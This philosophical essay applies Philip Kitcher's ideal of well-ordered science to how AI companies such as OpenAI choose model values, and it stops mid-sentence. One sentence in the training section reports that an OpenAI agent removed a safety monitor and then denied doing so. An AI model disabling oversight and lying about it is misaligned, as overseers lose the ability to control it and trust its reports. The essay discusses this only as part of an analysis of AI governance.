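# Well-Ordered Science and Informed Deliberation as a Standard for Choosing AI Values

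## How values get into AI systems, and who might decide them

Value-setting means deciding how an AI system should behave where people disagree about what is good or right. Any company that offers a chatbot has to do it. The company must decide, for example, whether the chatbot should help with a business plan for a tobacco company without raising the ethics of selling tobacco, and whether it should argue for one side of a political dispute when nobody has asked it to. At present, employees of the companies that build these systems make nearly all of these decisions. Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar arrangement in research, where specialists choose which questions to pursue on everyone else's behalf. Under Philip Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science, those choices should match what informed representatives of all the people affected would endorse after discussion.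 Whether that standard suits AI depends in part on how value-setting happens.

### From a written description to a trained model

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is first trained to predict text. Its developer runs it over an enormous body of writing and adjusts its internal numbers until it continues passages well. At that stage it will continue a sermon or a scam letter equally fluently, and getting it to behave in a particular way takes further work.

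Developers usually start by writing a model specification, a description of how their AI model should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its version the Model Spec, and its rival Anthropic calls its own a constitution. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may comment or propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a broad group from across the company's departments approves the final wording. The drafters usually aim to describe behaviour somewhere between what the models already do and what they should do three months later.

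In the next stage, training, raters commonly see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many such picks to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r. The developer usually assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so a wider gap in score means a more lopsided preference. If 70% of raters prefer A, the fitted gap is about 0.85. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The 30% who preferred B narrow the gap, but A still has the higher score, so training pushes the model towards A for everybody.

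Another language model can do the rater's job. The developer gives it the written principles and has it judge which answer fits them better. This costs less and ties the training more closely to the text, though the judging model's own reading of a vague word like "harm" comes along with it. OpenAI also uses a technique it calls deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through written rules before it answers. (The name has nothing to do with deliberation among citizens.)

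The people who draft the specification help set an AI system's values. Those who recruit the raters, write the raters' instructions or choose the judging model also help set them, mostly out of public view.

OpenAI then tests its models on a set of scenarios meant to cover as much of the Spec as possible, and it expects to find gaps between the Spec and the models' behaviour. Training may lag behind a new version of the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. When OpenAI finds a mismatch, it corrects either the model's behaviour or the Spec. The mismatches can be serious. A week before the latest revision, the company disclosed that one of its AI agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026,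 *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Even if the public agreed on every word of a specification, it would still need to know how closely the model followed it.

Revisions are frequent and often small. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the changes of 18 August 2026: clearer principles on how the model should relate to teenagers, guidance on questions with a false premise, a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and the removal of advice that only older models needed.

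### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It is the eighth since May 2024, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares it with the August text. OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it did so because models now take more consequential actions and need some understanding of human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

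The five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec settle very little by themselves. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that few people would object to any of them and that they often conflict. The Spec relies mostly on a ranking of instructions that OpenAI calls the chain of command. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, outside developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

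The Spec gives each principle one of five levels of authority: Root, System, Developer, User or Guideline. No message in a conversation can override a Root principle. One Root principle, added in October, requires the model to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct or shut it down. Only OpenAI can set System rules, which may vary with the product or the user's age. Developers can change Developer-level principles, and users can set aside User-level principles by explicitly asking. A Guideline can be overridden without an explicit request if the context makes clear that the person wants something else. Users can set aside the requirement that the model approach questions objectively. The model may argue one side if a user or developer asks, but it should not guess which side they would like to hear.

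日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI wants to put as many instructions as possible at the Guideline level, to give users the most freedom and avoid being overprotective. That preference for individual choice is itself a value, and people who care more about protecting the vulnerable, or about what the community thinks proper, would classify some instructions differently. People can also disagree about what kind of principle something is. When OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance, it also removed an instruction to love humanity. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style, and would have given the instruction a higher level instead.

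### A user, an earlier promise and a lava cake

One example in the new Spec shows how a small product decision can depend on an old moral question. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. The model could place the order, refuse, or ask a question first.

OpenAI counts it as a violation to simply order the cake, which ignores the earlier request, or to flatly refuse, which gives that request too much weight. In the approved response, the assistant asks whether the user means this as a deliberate exception or would prefer to wait a little before deciding.

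If a user who earlier asked for help resisting desserts now asks for a cake, there are good reasons for the model to ask whether they want to make an exception. Adults may change their minds, and the model cannot tell whether the user is giving in to an impulse or celebrating a birthday. Refusing would let a company's software control what someone eats because of a remark that may be months old. But a person who asks for protection against impulse has usually foreseen how they would answer when the impulse came. If one tap on "yes, an exception" is enough to release them, the protection fails exactly when it was meant to work. Someone who thinks promises to oneself should bind will want the model to refuse, at least for an hour. Others will find even the question intrusive, because they did not ask to discuss their resolutions.

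The Spec rejects two extremes in a passage Mowshowitz quotes at length. Purely literal obedience wastes the model's abilities, while a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants takes the choice away from them. The model should therefore consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again, and may raise such points, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's considered view as a decision the user has made. This is a defensible but contestable position with a long history in liberal thought. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples teach little about hard cases because several considerations already dictate the answer. The cake example may seem to be one of these because the stakes are so low, but the disagreement is harder to dismiss if the user wants to make a late-night deposit at a gambling site instead.

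More knowledge of the technology would not end this disagreement. Engineers can measure how often users regret an order, or how often the model misreads an old request, but no measurement can settle how much a person's past resolve should count against their present wish. OpenAI accepts the general point, writing that models often work where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that greater intelligence does not reveal which trade-offs to make.

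### Three candidates for the decision

Letting users pick their own values, as OpenAI's adjustable defaults partly do, reduces the number of choices that anyone has to make for everyone, but it cannot eliminate them. Many people will never change a default, so its author has in effect chosen for them. Root rules are designed so that users cannot change them. And in the case of the cake, the user has already given two conflicting instructions, so someone still has to decide which one counts.

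The developer and its experts could go on choosing the system's values. They understand the system, see its failures early and can fix a bad rule within weeks. They can also write rules precise enough to train on, which is hard. OpenAI reports that real consensus is often possible once the drafters set out the trade-offs exactly. This reflects well on the drafting, though agreement among colleagues who chose to work at the same firm is weak evidence of what people in other countries and occupations would accept. But nobody outside the company authorised these people to choose, and the company has interests of its own. In March 2026 OpenAI listed maintaining its own licence to operate as one of three goals behind the Spec, alongside empowering users and preventing serious harm. Constantin reports that, with the October version, OpenAI asked the public where they disagreed with the balance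 it had struck. However, only people who read such documents are likely to respond, and OpenAI decides what to do with their comments. Some developers' trials of public input into model behaviour have gone further than inviting comments.

A vote or an opinion poll would give everyone an equal say at modest cost. It needs a social choice rule, which is a rule that turns individual rankings into one group ranking or decision, and the choice of rule can change the result. Suppose that 100 people rank the three responses to the request for cake:

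| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Order it | Ask | Refuse |
| 35 | Refuse | Ask | Order it |
| 25 | Ask | Order it | Refuse |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the model orders the cake, the first choice of 40 people. If the winner must beat each rival head to head, the model asks, because 60 people prefer asking to ordering and 65 prefer asking to refusing. With other rankings there may be no such winner, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century.

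The larger problem with polls is that most respondents have never considered the question, and a sensible rule would not fix that. They answer in a few seconds, without knowing what the model can remember about them or how each policy would affect people unlike them. Their answers are sincere, but a week of learning about the subject might reverse many of them.

Informed deliberation tries to supply that acquaintance before anyone counts opinions. One form is the mini-public, a small group, usually chosen by lot to mirror a population, that learns about an issue and deliberates on it. A citizens' assembly is a familiar kind and normally ends with recommendations. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they are briefed, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. Participants need not agree, because the result is the change between the two surveys.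 Both methods aim to find out what ordinary people think once they have had the time and materials to consider an issue.

Whoever writes an assembly's briefing and picks its experts can tilt the outcome without lying, and a developer that pays for the assembly has a motive to do so. People who didn't take part may also see no reason to accept the conclusions of a few dozen or a few hundred strangers. OpenAI has issued eight versions of its Spec in under thirty months, so an assembly that needs several months to recruit, learn and report could easily finish its work on a text that the company has already replaced. An assembly would therefore be better suited to deciding lasting principles than specific wording.

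### Why a debate about science bears on this

A research council that divides its money between a malaria vaccine and a treatment for a rare cancer needs two kinds of judgment. Specialists can say how close each is to success and what a trial would cost. But their expertise gives them no special authority on whether to put the illness of many poor people ahead of the desperate need of a few. The two judgments are hard to separate in practice, because nobody can weigh the options sensibly without knowing what is feasible. Most of the patients whose lives depend on the decision never learn about it.

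Choosing values for AI has the same structure. The people at OpenAI who wrote the example about the cake needed to know what their model can infer from an old conversation, and to have a view about self-control and freedom. The values chosen also affect many people who never use the product, such as the recipient of an angry email that a model helped to write. OpenAI recognises this. 日本時事新聞 reports that, under the value of care, the model should consider the people who appear in a task and those who will rely on its results. But the chain of command gives authority to OpenAI, developers and users, and none to the email's recipient, whose protection under the Spec depends on what its drafters thought right.

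## Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the book that introduced well-ordered science, the Columbia University philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that science aims at significant truths rather than at every truth. Nobody would fund a count of the grains of sand on a particular beach, for example, even though the total would be a truth. Kitcher's view therefore requires somebody to decide which truths are significant.

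Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, considers several ways of defining significance without mentioning human interests, and all of them have problems. Leading to other truths does not make a truth significant if those other truths are trivial. Counting truths does not help, since almost any inquiry could yield infinitely many. Knowing more is better than knowing strictly less, but researchers hardly ever face that choice. Someone who learns how the malaria parasite evades the immune system does not learn everything they would have learned by studying a rare cancer.

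Kitcher concludes that significance depends on what people care about. Some questions matter only because of their connection with others. Magnus gives the example of syphilis. Before scientists found the bacterium that causes it, they studied how cases varied with climate and season, hoping for a clue to the cause. That question lost its importance once they had found the bacterium. Kitcher draws such connections as "significance graphs", with arrows running from one question to the next. The first arrows start from either a practical need or curiosity, like a child's about dinosaurs. People differ in what they need and what they are curious about, so a council that funds the rare cancer ahead of malaria is acting on somebody's values, even if every scientist it employs simply follows the evidence.

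To settle whose values these should be, Kitcher appeals to the democratic ideals that his readers already share and considers what citizens would decide if they deliberated under much better conditions than real ones. He rejects elitism, which leaves the choice to scientists and the people who pay them, and what he calls vulgar democracy, which is majority rule by people who have not learned about the options. He also does not try to calculate the best agenda directly. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, explains that Kitcher doubts there is an objective measure of how well a life goes and has no method for adding up different people's interests.

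### The procedure of 2001

The deliberation is imaginary, and its participants begin with whatever preferences they have. One may want a cure for the cancer that killed their sister, and another may want better telescopes.

Experts then tutor the participants, explaining what scientists already know, which questions are open, and why the answers would matter for practice or for understanding. The participants revise their wishes accordingly. Kitcher (2013), in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, wants the tutors to teach some history as well. The biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan chose to study fruit flies instead of studying human heredity directly, and this eventually led to the molecular biology behind much of modern medicine. A participant who hears that story may now ask for basic research on cells instead of a crash programme on one cancer. The revised wish is a tutored preference,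 which is what a person wants after learning what the options are and what each would lead to.

The participants then tell one another what they want and why. Each recognises that the others have an equal right to pursue their aspirations, and adjusts their own preferences again. They try to agree on a list of research goals and on how much weight to give each. If they cannot reach a consensus, they vote.

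*Science's Social Responsibility*, Dale Jamieson's review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology (2002), describes what happens once the goals are fixed. A panel of impartial experts estimates the chances that various projects would deliver what the participants want, and reports where its members are unsure or disagree. A disinterested arbitrator uses these estimates to draw up several possible agendas, each dividing the available money and people differently. The participants discuss the costs, the benefits and any moral objections to the research, then vote for the agenda that best reflects the wishes of the community. After the research is done, they deliberate again about how to apply and share the results.

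In this procedure, experts estimate how likely a project is to succeed, and the participants decide how much its success would matter. The participants' final decision is still hard, because dividing research money among all the projects can leave each with too little. Kitcher points out that a line of research usually becomes more likely to succeed as more people join it, up to a point. Suppose each problem needs about six teams to have a decent chance of being solved, and twelve teams are available for four problems. Three teams on each would probably solve nothing. The participants would do better to pick two problems, even if some of them care most about the other two. They may also reasonably prefer a project that is unlikely to succeed but could save millions of lives to a safe project with modest benefits.

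The final vote has little in common with vulgar democracy because the voters know the options and have listened to each other, but some of them may still lose. The procedure also needs a social choice rule, and a different rule could select a different agenda, just as different rules selected different responses to the request for cake.

### What the participants must know and how they must care

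In *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), Kitcher distinguished two kinds of condition on the participants. According to the passages quoted in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* (Larroulet Philippi, 2019), the cognitive condition requires participants to understand the various lines of research, what each might accomplish, and how its findings would affect other people. They must also know how those people's wishes change as those people learn the same things.

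The affective condition is mutual engagement, which requires each participant to give weight to the wishes the others form once they are informed. Suppose a farmer asks for a stronger pesticide, learns that it would ruin the soil within ten years, and now wants a crop that resists the pest. The other participants should give some weight to the wish for the resistant crop, but need not give any to the abandoned wish for the pesticide. Mutual engagement also does not allow them to decide that the farmer would be happier in a city.

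Participants need to be both well informed and concerned for others. Well-informed but selfish participants would bargain, and the largest group could fund research on its own diseases knowing who would die as a result. Kind but ignorant participants might fund a vaccine that has to stay cold, unaware that nobody can deliver it to the villages that need it.

Kitcher (2012) describes this caring in more detail in his account of ethics, *Précis of The Ethical Project*. Participants first discard desires that conflict with moral rules they already share. Each then sees what another person wants and gives it some priority, which Kitcher calls primitive mirroring. When two people's wishes still clash, the others turn to extended mirroring, in which they consider many other people's reactions to the clash, how people assess those reactions, and so on. To reach a verdict, a participant needs a "scheme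 of balancing", for which Kitcher offers no formula. Participants who still disagree must state their schemes openly and discuss how each scheme takes account of everyone's predicament. Two people could therefore know all the facts, care sincerely about everybody, and still rank malaria and the rare cancer differently.

### The 10/90 gap and the fair-share principle

Kitcher's main example of badly ordered science is medical research. According to Jupp's *The 10/90 Gap*, less than 10% of the $73 billion that governments and companies spent on health research each year went to 90% of the world's health problems.

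Reiss and Kitcher (2009) propose the fair-share principle for dividing research money among diseases in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*. Under this principle, when two diseases are about equally tractable, the money should be proportional to the suffering they cause. For example, if a respiratory infection causes twice as much suffering as a certain cancer, and scientists have equally promising approaches to both, the infection should get about twice the money.

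A common unit of burden is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is roughly one year of healthy life lost to death or disability. Reiss and Kitcher give figures for 2001, when the world spent an average of $72 on research for every DALY lost. Multiplying each disease's burden by $72 gives its approximate fair share:

| Condition | Burden (million DALYs) | Research funding ($ million) | Fair share ($ million) |
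|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 46.49 | 288 | 3,350 |
| Tuberculosis | 34.74 | 378 | 2,500 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 148.19 | 9,402 | 10,700 |
| Diabetes | 16.19 | 1,653 | 1,170 |

On these figures, malaria research received about a twelfth of its fair share, and diabetes research about 40% more than its share. Reiss and Kitcher also report a more extreme estimate, from an earlier source, that malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea and tuberculosis together made up 21% of the world's disease burden and received 0.31% of the funds. That is a nearly seventyfold shortfall, but the 0.31% is hard to reconcile with the table, in which malaria and tuberculosis alone receive about 0.6%. Kitcher later wrote that many diseases of the poor are underfunded by a factor of 100 or more. The size of the gap evidently depends on the diseases and the accounting, but for malaria and tuberculosis it is large even on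 the lowest of these estimates.

The cause is mostly commercial. Reiss and Kitcher take $800 million as the average cost of developing a drug, and count a disease as neglected when

Nx < 800,000,000,

where N is the expected number of patients and x is what the average patient could pay in a year, in dollars. For a disease found almost entirely among the poor, x is probably less than 10. Five million such patients could then pay at most $50 million. Leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, killed about 51,000 people in 2002, and most of those who catch it live on less than $2 a day. To cover the cost of one drug, everyone it killed in a year would have had to pay more than $15,000.

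Kitcher (2002), in *Reply to Helen Longino*, complains that companies invest more in halting hair loss than in a vaccine for tuberculosis, and blames the "raw (untutored) preferences of the rich and powerful". Ignorance is only part of the problem. Even if every customer in the rich world understood leishmaniasis perfectly, companies would still have little reason to develop a drug for people who cannot buy it, because the wishes of the poor count for very little in a market. Kitcher's deliberation would change this mainly by giving the poor representatives and by requiring the other participants to care about what the poor want.

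Kitcher thinks that ideal deliberators would adopt the fair-share principle, and Reiss and Kitcher treat it as a necessary condition of well-ordered science. Larroulet Philippi replies that nothing in the ideal favours this principle over others. The deliberators might instead prioritise diseases that strike the people who are already worst off. They might also give little weight to tractability, because patients do not choose which disease they get, and so put equal effort into an easy disease and a hard one, or even more into the hard one so that both groups of patients had similar prospects. The principle also does not help in comparing medicine with education or cosmology, because no unit like the DALY covers all three.

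Wang (2025), in *On the unfairness of the fair share principle for health research*, objects that estimates of disease burden count the immediate causes of ill health and leave out social ones, so a budget based on them will neglect research on public health. Chagas disease would be an example. It spreads in the cracked walls of poor rural houses, so research on cheap building materials might prevent many cases, but that is not research on any particular disease.

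These objections do not defeat the case against the 10/90 gap. Keren rejects Kitcher's ideal but accepts that the neglect of poor people's diseases is unjustifiable on any plausible version of egalitarianism. That agreement also means nobody needs an imaginary deliberation to see that the gap is wrong. The ideal would be more useful if it could settle less clear-cut questions, such as how much extra money a disease should get because its victims are poor, but Kitcher's readers can derive several different answers to such questions from it.

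### Why nobody should stage the full discussion

Readers often mistook Kitcher's 2001 procedure for a plan. In 2002 the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds a rival account of objectivity, described it as a vision of how to govern science. Kitcher thought that she understood the difference between an ideal and a procedure for approaching it, but that many others did not, so he explained it. In criminal justice, for example, the aim is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but that aim alone does not tell us whether juries or judges come closer to achieving it. Kitcher said that working out how to govern science would require a great deal of empirical knowledge that he lacked, and he invited social scientists to help.

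Science is well-ordered if its priorities match those that the ideal deliberation would produce, however they came about. A minister could achieve this by setting the right budget by luck, and actual deliberation doesn't guarantee it. Larroulet Philippi calls this an "ideal-answer" standard, in contrast to an "ideal-procedure" standard such as fair elections. An election result has authority because people actually voted, so a correct guess about how they would have voted can't replace it.

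In the 2001 book Kitcher wrote that a vast discussion imitating the ideal would quite probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because dealings between non-ideal people are "both imperfect and costly". Real participants get tired, misunderstand the science and defend their own interests. If millions of them went through the same steps as the ideal deliberators, they could easily reach different conclusions, and the process would use money that might have gone to research. By 2011 Kitcher wanted the conversation to include people who have not been born, and he called actually holding any such conversation impossible.

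Kitcher still thinks that the ideal can guide reform. He suggests a systematic survey of what science has achieved and which lines of research look promising, and an equally thorough review of human needs, including those of people in countries too poor to fund research. A representative group, fully tutored in both, could then try to balance the available resources among the world's different groups. He expects its conclusions to be less biased than those we have now, though not the ideal ones. His 2011 proposals also include deliberative polls, but these schemes give real citizens much less power than the imagined citizens in his ideal. Richardson notes, in *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society*, that the real citizens would mostly carry information between scientists and the public, and might only occasionally arbitrate a difficult question.

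Critics dispute whether anyone can know what the ideal deliberators would conclude, and why their conclusions should bind people who never took part.

### What changed in 2011

Kitcher's 2001 version of the ideal has deliberators from a single democratic society, while his 2011 version has them represent the whole world's population and future generations. He defends the change by challenging anyone who prefers national agendas to explain why people should be divided by nationality. If each country may plan research for its own citizens, he asks, why not give people a say in proportion to the tax they pay? He also doubts that anyone could make a compelling case for ignoring the needs of poor countries in a discussion where those countries had representatives.

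Kitcher also changed the stage at which moral and political values enter his account. Brown, in a review of *Science in a Democratic Society*, explains that in the 2001 version scientists could work out which questions were significant from practical uses and natural curiosity, and these values entered later, when the community chose an agenda. In the 2011 version, the significant problems are defined as the ones that the ideal deliberation would pick.

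In his largest extension of the ideal, Kitcher applies it to more than the choice of questions. Irzık and Kurtulmus, in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, describe four stages that he now wants to be well-ordered: choosing what to investigate, submitting results, certifying them as public knowledge, and passing them on for use. Kitcher was responding to public distrust of science on subjects such as evolution, climate change and genetically modified food.

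Democratic deliberation has a role in certification because scientists never have complete evidence and must decide how much is enough. The answer reasonably depends on what would happen if they were wrong. Kitcher recalls that during the AIDS epidemic, some researchers wanted to continue a series of placebo-controlled trials before accepting new medicines, but eventually gave way to activists who pleaded for earlier access. Requiring stronger evidence reduced the risk of approving a useless drug, but more people died waiting. Kitcher's ideal deliberators would settle how close to the truth a result must be and how reliable the method behind it must be. Whether a particular drug met that standard would then depend on the evidence.

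Kitcher also requires "ideal transparency", under which the public can see how scientists come to accept a claim and so has some reason to trust them. This is a separate requirement because a scientific community could apply excellent standards and still be disbelieved if nobody outside it understood those standards.

### Ideal endorsement: the same test for ethics

Kitcher's account of ethics, published the same year, explains why he trusts conversation so much. He thinks humans invented ethics to cope with the recurring problem that people care about each other enough to live together, but not enough to do so smoothly. In his view, there are no ethical experts because there is no independent moral truth for an expert to discover. He thinks people make moral progress by solving such problems together.

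Kitcher's favourite example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker whose employer asked him to write a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it but felt uneasy, and over the following months he thought about it and discussed it with other Quakers. These discussions, and arguments with defenders of slavery, left him determined to oppose slavery, and his opposition grew stronger over years of travelling, preaching and writing. Kitcher argues that Woolman at no point perceived a moral fact that others had missed. Conversation changed his mind and later many other people's, even though the conversation was badly flawed and left out enslaved people.

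The test of ideal endorsement appeals to a conversation without those flaws. As Brown states it, we should accept an ethical conclusion if and only if an ideal conversation would endorse it. This is a strong claim because it makes the conversation's endorsement enough for a conclusion to be acceptable, and no tradition, scripture or philosopher's argument can substitute for it.

Kitcher's ideal conversation must include all human beings, present and future, and perhaps sentient animals. Slaveholders could not reach a valid agreement about slavery among themselves, even if they discussed it politely, and people alive today could not decide among themselves how much to damage the climate. Kitcher leaves the status of animals open, which is a serious gap because the answer could change the verdict on farming and medical experiments.

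It must also take place under perfect mutual engagement, which works as it does for science, and be free from factual error. The second requirement is far more contentious here than in science, because Kitcher counts the belief that a transcendent being prescribes how we should act as a mistake about the natural world. Tutors in a debate about malaria would correct errors that almost any specialist would recognise, but in a debate about assisted dying they would, on Kitcher's view, begin by removing the reasons that many participants consider most important. Religious participants could fairly complain that this decided the argument against them before it started. Tutors could instead correct only errors that people of different faiths can recognise as errors, but agreement would then be harder to reach.

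Finally, the conversation must aim at serious equality of opportunity for everyone to have a worthwhile life, which builds a substantive moral goal into the test. Jamieson had asked in 2002 what would stop Kitcher's deliberators from adopting a research policy that greatly benefited everyone except the very worst off, who would become slightly poorer. Nothing in the 2001 procedure clearly ruled this out. A commitment to equal opportunity is at least the start of an answer, but it also makes the test less neutral, because somebody who values great achievements above equality must give up that ranking to take part. Kitcher presents the goal as a proposal and argues that it fits the rest of his view, since he thinks mutually engaged people would probably endorse it. Readers who already accept mutual engagement will find this defence more reassuring than those who do not.

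Consensus may fail in ethics too, though Kitcher is fairly hopeful about reaching it, partly because loving families and close communities often work through difficult problems. If a disagreement persists because the facts are unsettled, he would let groups try out different answers in their own lives, within limits. Each group should tolerate the others when it can see that they would be reasoning properly if their factual beliefs were true. He also accepts that different traditions could keep improving forever without converging, so some moral disagreements may never end and ideal endorsement would not select one answer to them.

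### Whether *Moral Progress* alters the test

Kitcher returned to the subject in *Moral Progress* (2021), under the new name of democratic contractualism. Kellogg's (2022) review of the book lists the view's eleven principles. Its core is still that moral inquiry is an ideal conversation among informed and mutually engaged participants, and that a solution is justified if such a conversation would endorse it.

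The scope is narrower, however, because an inquiry now begins with a particular situation that some person or group resents. The conversation must represent everyone with a stake in that situation, which will not always mean all of humanity. Proposals must fit the best information available at the time, a standard that real people can sometimes meet. None of the eleven principles names equal opportunity for a worthwhile life as the goal, although two guard against arbitrary limits on the kinds of life open to particular groups.

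Those two principles repair a weakness in mutual engagement. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) describes this weakness, which Kitcher calls false consciousness. If a society teaches women that certain ambitions are not for them, many women may sincerely say they have no such ambitions, and sympathetic men who give full weight to their wishes will change nothing. Kitcher's remedy is for societies to review such restrictions periodically, even when nobody complains. The earlier versions relied on information to improve people's wishes, but learning about the available options may do little for someone who has been taught that those options are for other people.

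Kitcher has also become more willing to apply the method. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Julia Hermann reports that he intends it for real people. His principles still refer to what an ideal conversation would endorse, so a real one can only approximate the standard. But when Hermann asked how to set up such conversations about global warming, he said France's Citizens' Convention on Climate was a good start. He added that similar groups should meet all over the world and then talk to each other.

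## Applying the ideal to an AI developer's choices

Kitcher's ideal can be applied to an AI company's choice of research problems and to its decisions about how its models behave when people disagree about right and wrong. In both cases, one can ask whether informed representatives of everyone affected would endorse the company's choices. Kitcher's theory already covers research, but applying it to models' values extends it from science to products, and hardly anyone seems to have tried this while citing Kitcher. The nearest recent work, *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026), cites him on who should choose research questions, not on what a model should value.

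### Whether AI companies should be proving theorems

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Later that week, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the field's highest prize, issued a declaration, which Howlett describes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. They wrote that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, and that the goals of the companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned".

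The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sign of progress, because nobody could do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. An AI system can now produce a solution quickly, with no proper write-up. The medallists call problem-solving a "tool and proxy" for understanding, and fear that mass-producing answers will damage the understanding that those answers once indicated.

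In Kitcher's terms, this is a claim by specialists about which truths are significant, and he rejects leaving that decision to them. An engineer who needs to know whether an equation is well behaved may not care if anyone understands the proof. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, takes roughly this view in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not fully digested.

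Cohn (2026) gives the best answer to the engineer in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*. Cohn argues that understanding and usefulness cannot be separated, because people who lack the understanding cannot work out which question they need answered. A tutor in Kitcher's deliberation might tell the engineer this, and the engineer might then want to protect some research that has no obvious use. It is harder to say how much of this research the engineer would want to protect. Cohn appeals to thousands of years of intellectual history, but throughout that time answers were harder to get than they are now.

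Mathematicians also disagree among themselves. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a spectrum between colleagues who solve problems to gain understanding and those who seek understanding to solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, who helped organise a meeting of about 40 mathematicians for OpenAI and was about to join the company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the community had no consensus on what it wanted.

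The declaration gathered more than 7,200 signatures in five days. But people sign what they already agree with, and in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) regretted that the medallists had no time for the wider consultation behind the earlier Leiden Declaration. Harris, who wrote *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), helped to write that earlier declaration. The signatures are good evidence that the companies' agenda clashes with the wishes of one well-informed group, but much weaker evidence of what everyone affected would endorse. Kitcher's deliberators might also want OpenAI to spend less on famous problems, but for a different reason, which is that they would rather use the computers to work on malaria.

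### Kitcher on research for profit

M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent in Proofs and Prompts, writes that corporations have commercial objectives, so nobody had reason to expect them to want the same things as mathematicians. He adds that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they produce, so the profession helped create the standard it now criticizes.

Longino asked on what grounds privately funded research could come under the ideal of well-ordered science. In his 2002 reply, Kitcher found the question "somewhat peculiar" and argued that anyone committed to the ideal should strenuously resist the trend towards privatisation. He counted it a strength of the ideal that it treats handing research to the market as a disaster.

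Kitcher's reply supports strong suspicion of private value-setting, and a demand for evidence from the companies, more than it supports nationalising them. Read strictly, it condemns the AI industry whatever values the companies choose, because private companies build the leading models. But his reason is a prediction that research under market pressure will probably follow the untutored wishes of people with money. His standard is whether the choices match those of the ideal deliberation, and a private company could in principle meet it. A public laboratory could fail it, for instance if the government that owned the model wanted it to speak well of the government.

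The ideal also casts doubt on remedies that leave existing incentives in place. Reiss and Kitcher examined several schemes for neglected diseases that would add a reward, such as a government promise to buy a future vaccine, without otherwise changing the drug industry. They rejected these schemes, arguing that they ignored the core of the problem, and called for weaker intellectual property and more regulation. The equivalent in AI would be a company that pays for a citizens' panel while its revenue still depends on pleasing customers.

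The need to please customers can shape a model's values, because raters who pick the better of two answers are expressing raw preferences, as are users who switch to a chatbot they enjoy more. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a common view in the field holds that an AI system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible, and criticisms of this view have yet to change practice. Kitcher's complaint about hair loss and tuberculosis would also apply to values chosen this way.

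### Gabriel's case for a fair process

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) makes the argument closest to Kitcher's test in writing about AI. Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, thinks developers should stop looking for the true moral theory and look instead for a fair way to choose principles.

One of his reasons is that no existing theory looks like the whole truth. Each of the main Western candidates either has implications that nearly everyone finds wrong or leaves too much undecided. His other reason is stronger because it would hold even if somebody found the true theory. Evidence and argument could not convince all reasonable people, so a developer who built the theory into a powerful technology would be imposing it on those who still disagreed.

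Gabriel also explains why simpler targets fail. An AI system that follows instructions literally can give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. One that infers what people want from their behavior will be misled by addicts, and by people who ask for little because they have never had much. Serving the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed avoids many of these errors, but a fully informed person can still want to hurt someone. The same objection applies to tutored preferences, which is why Kitcher's ideal also requires mutual engagement.

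Gabriel considers three fair ways to choose:

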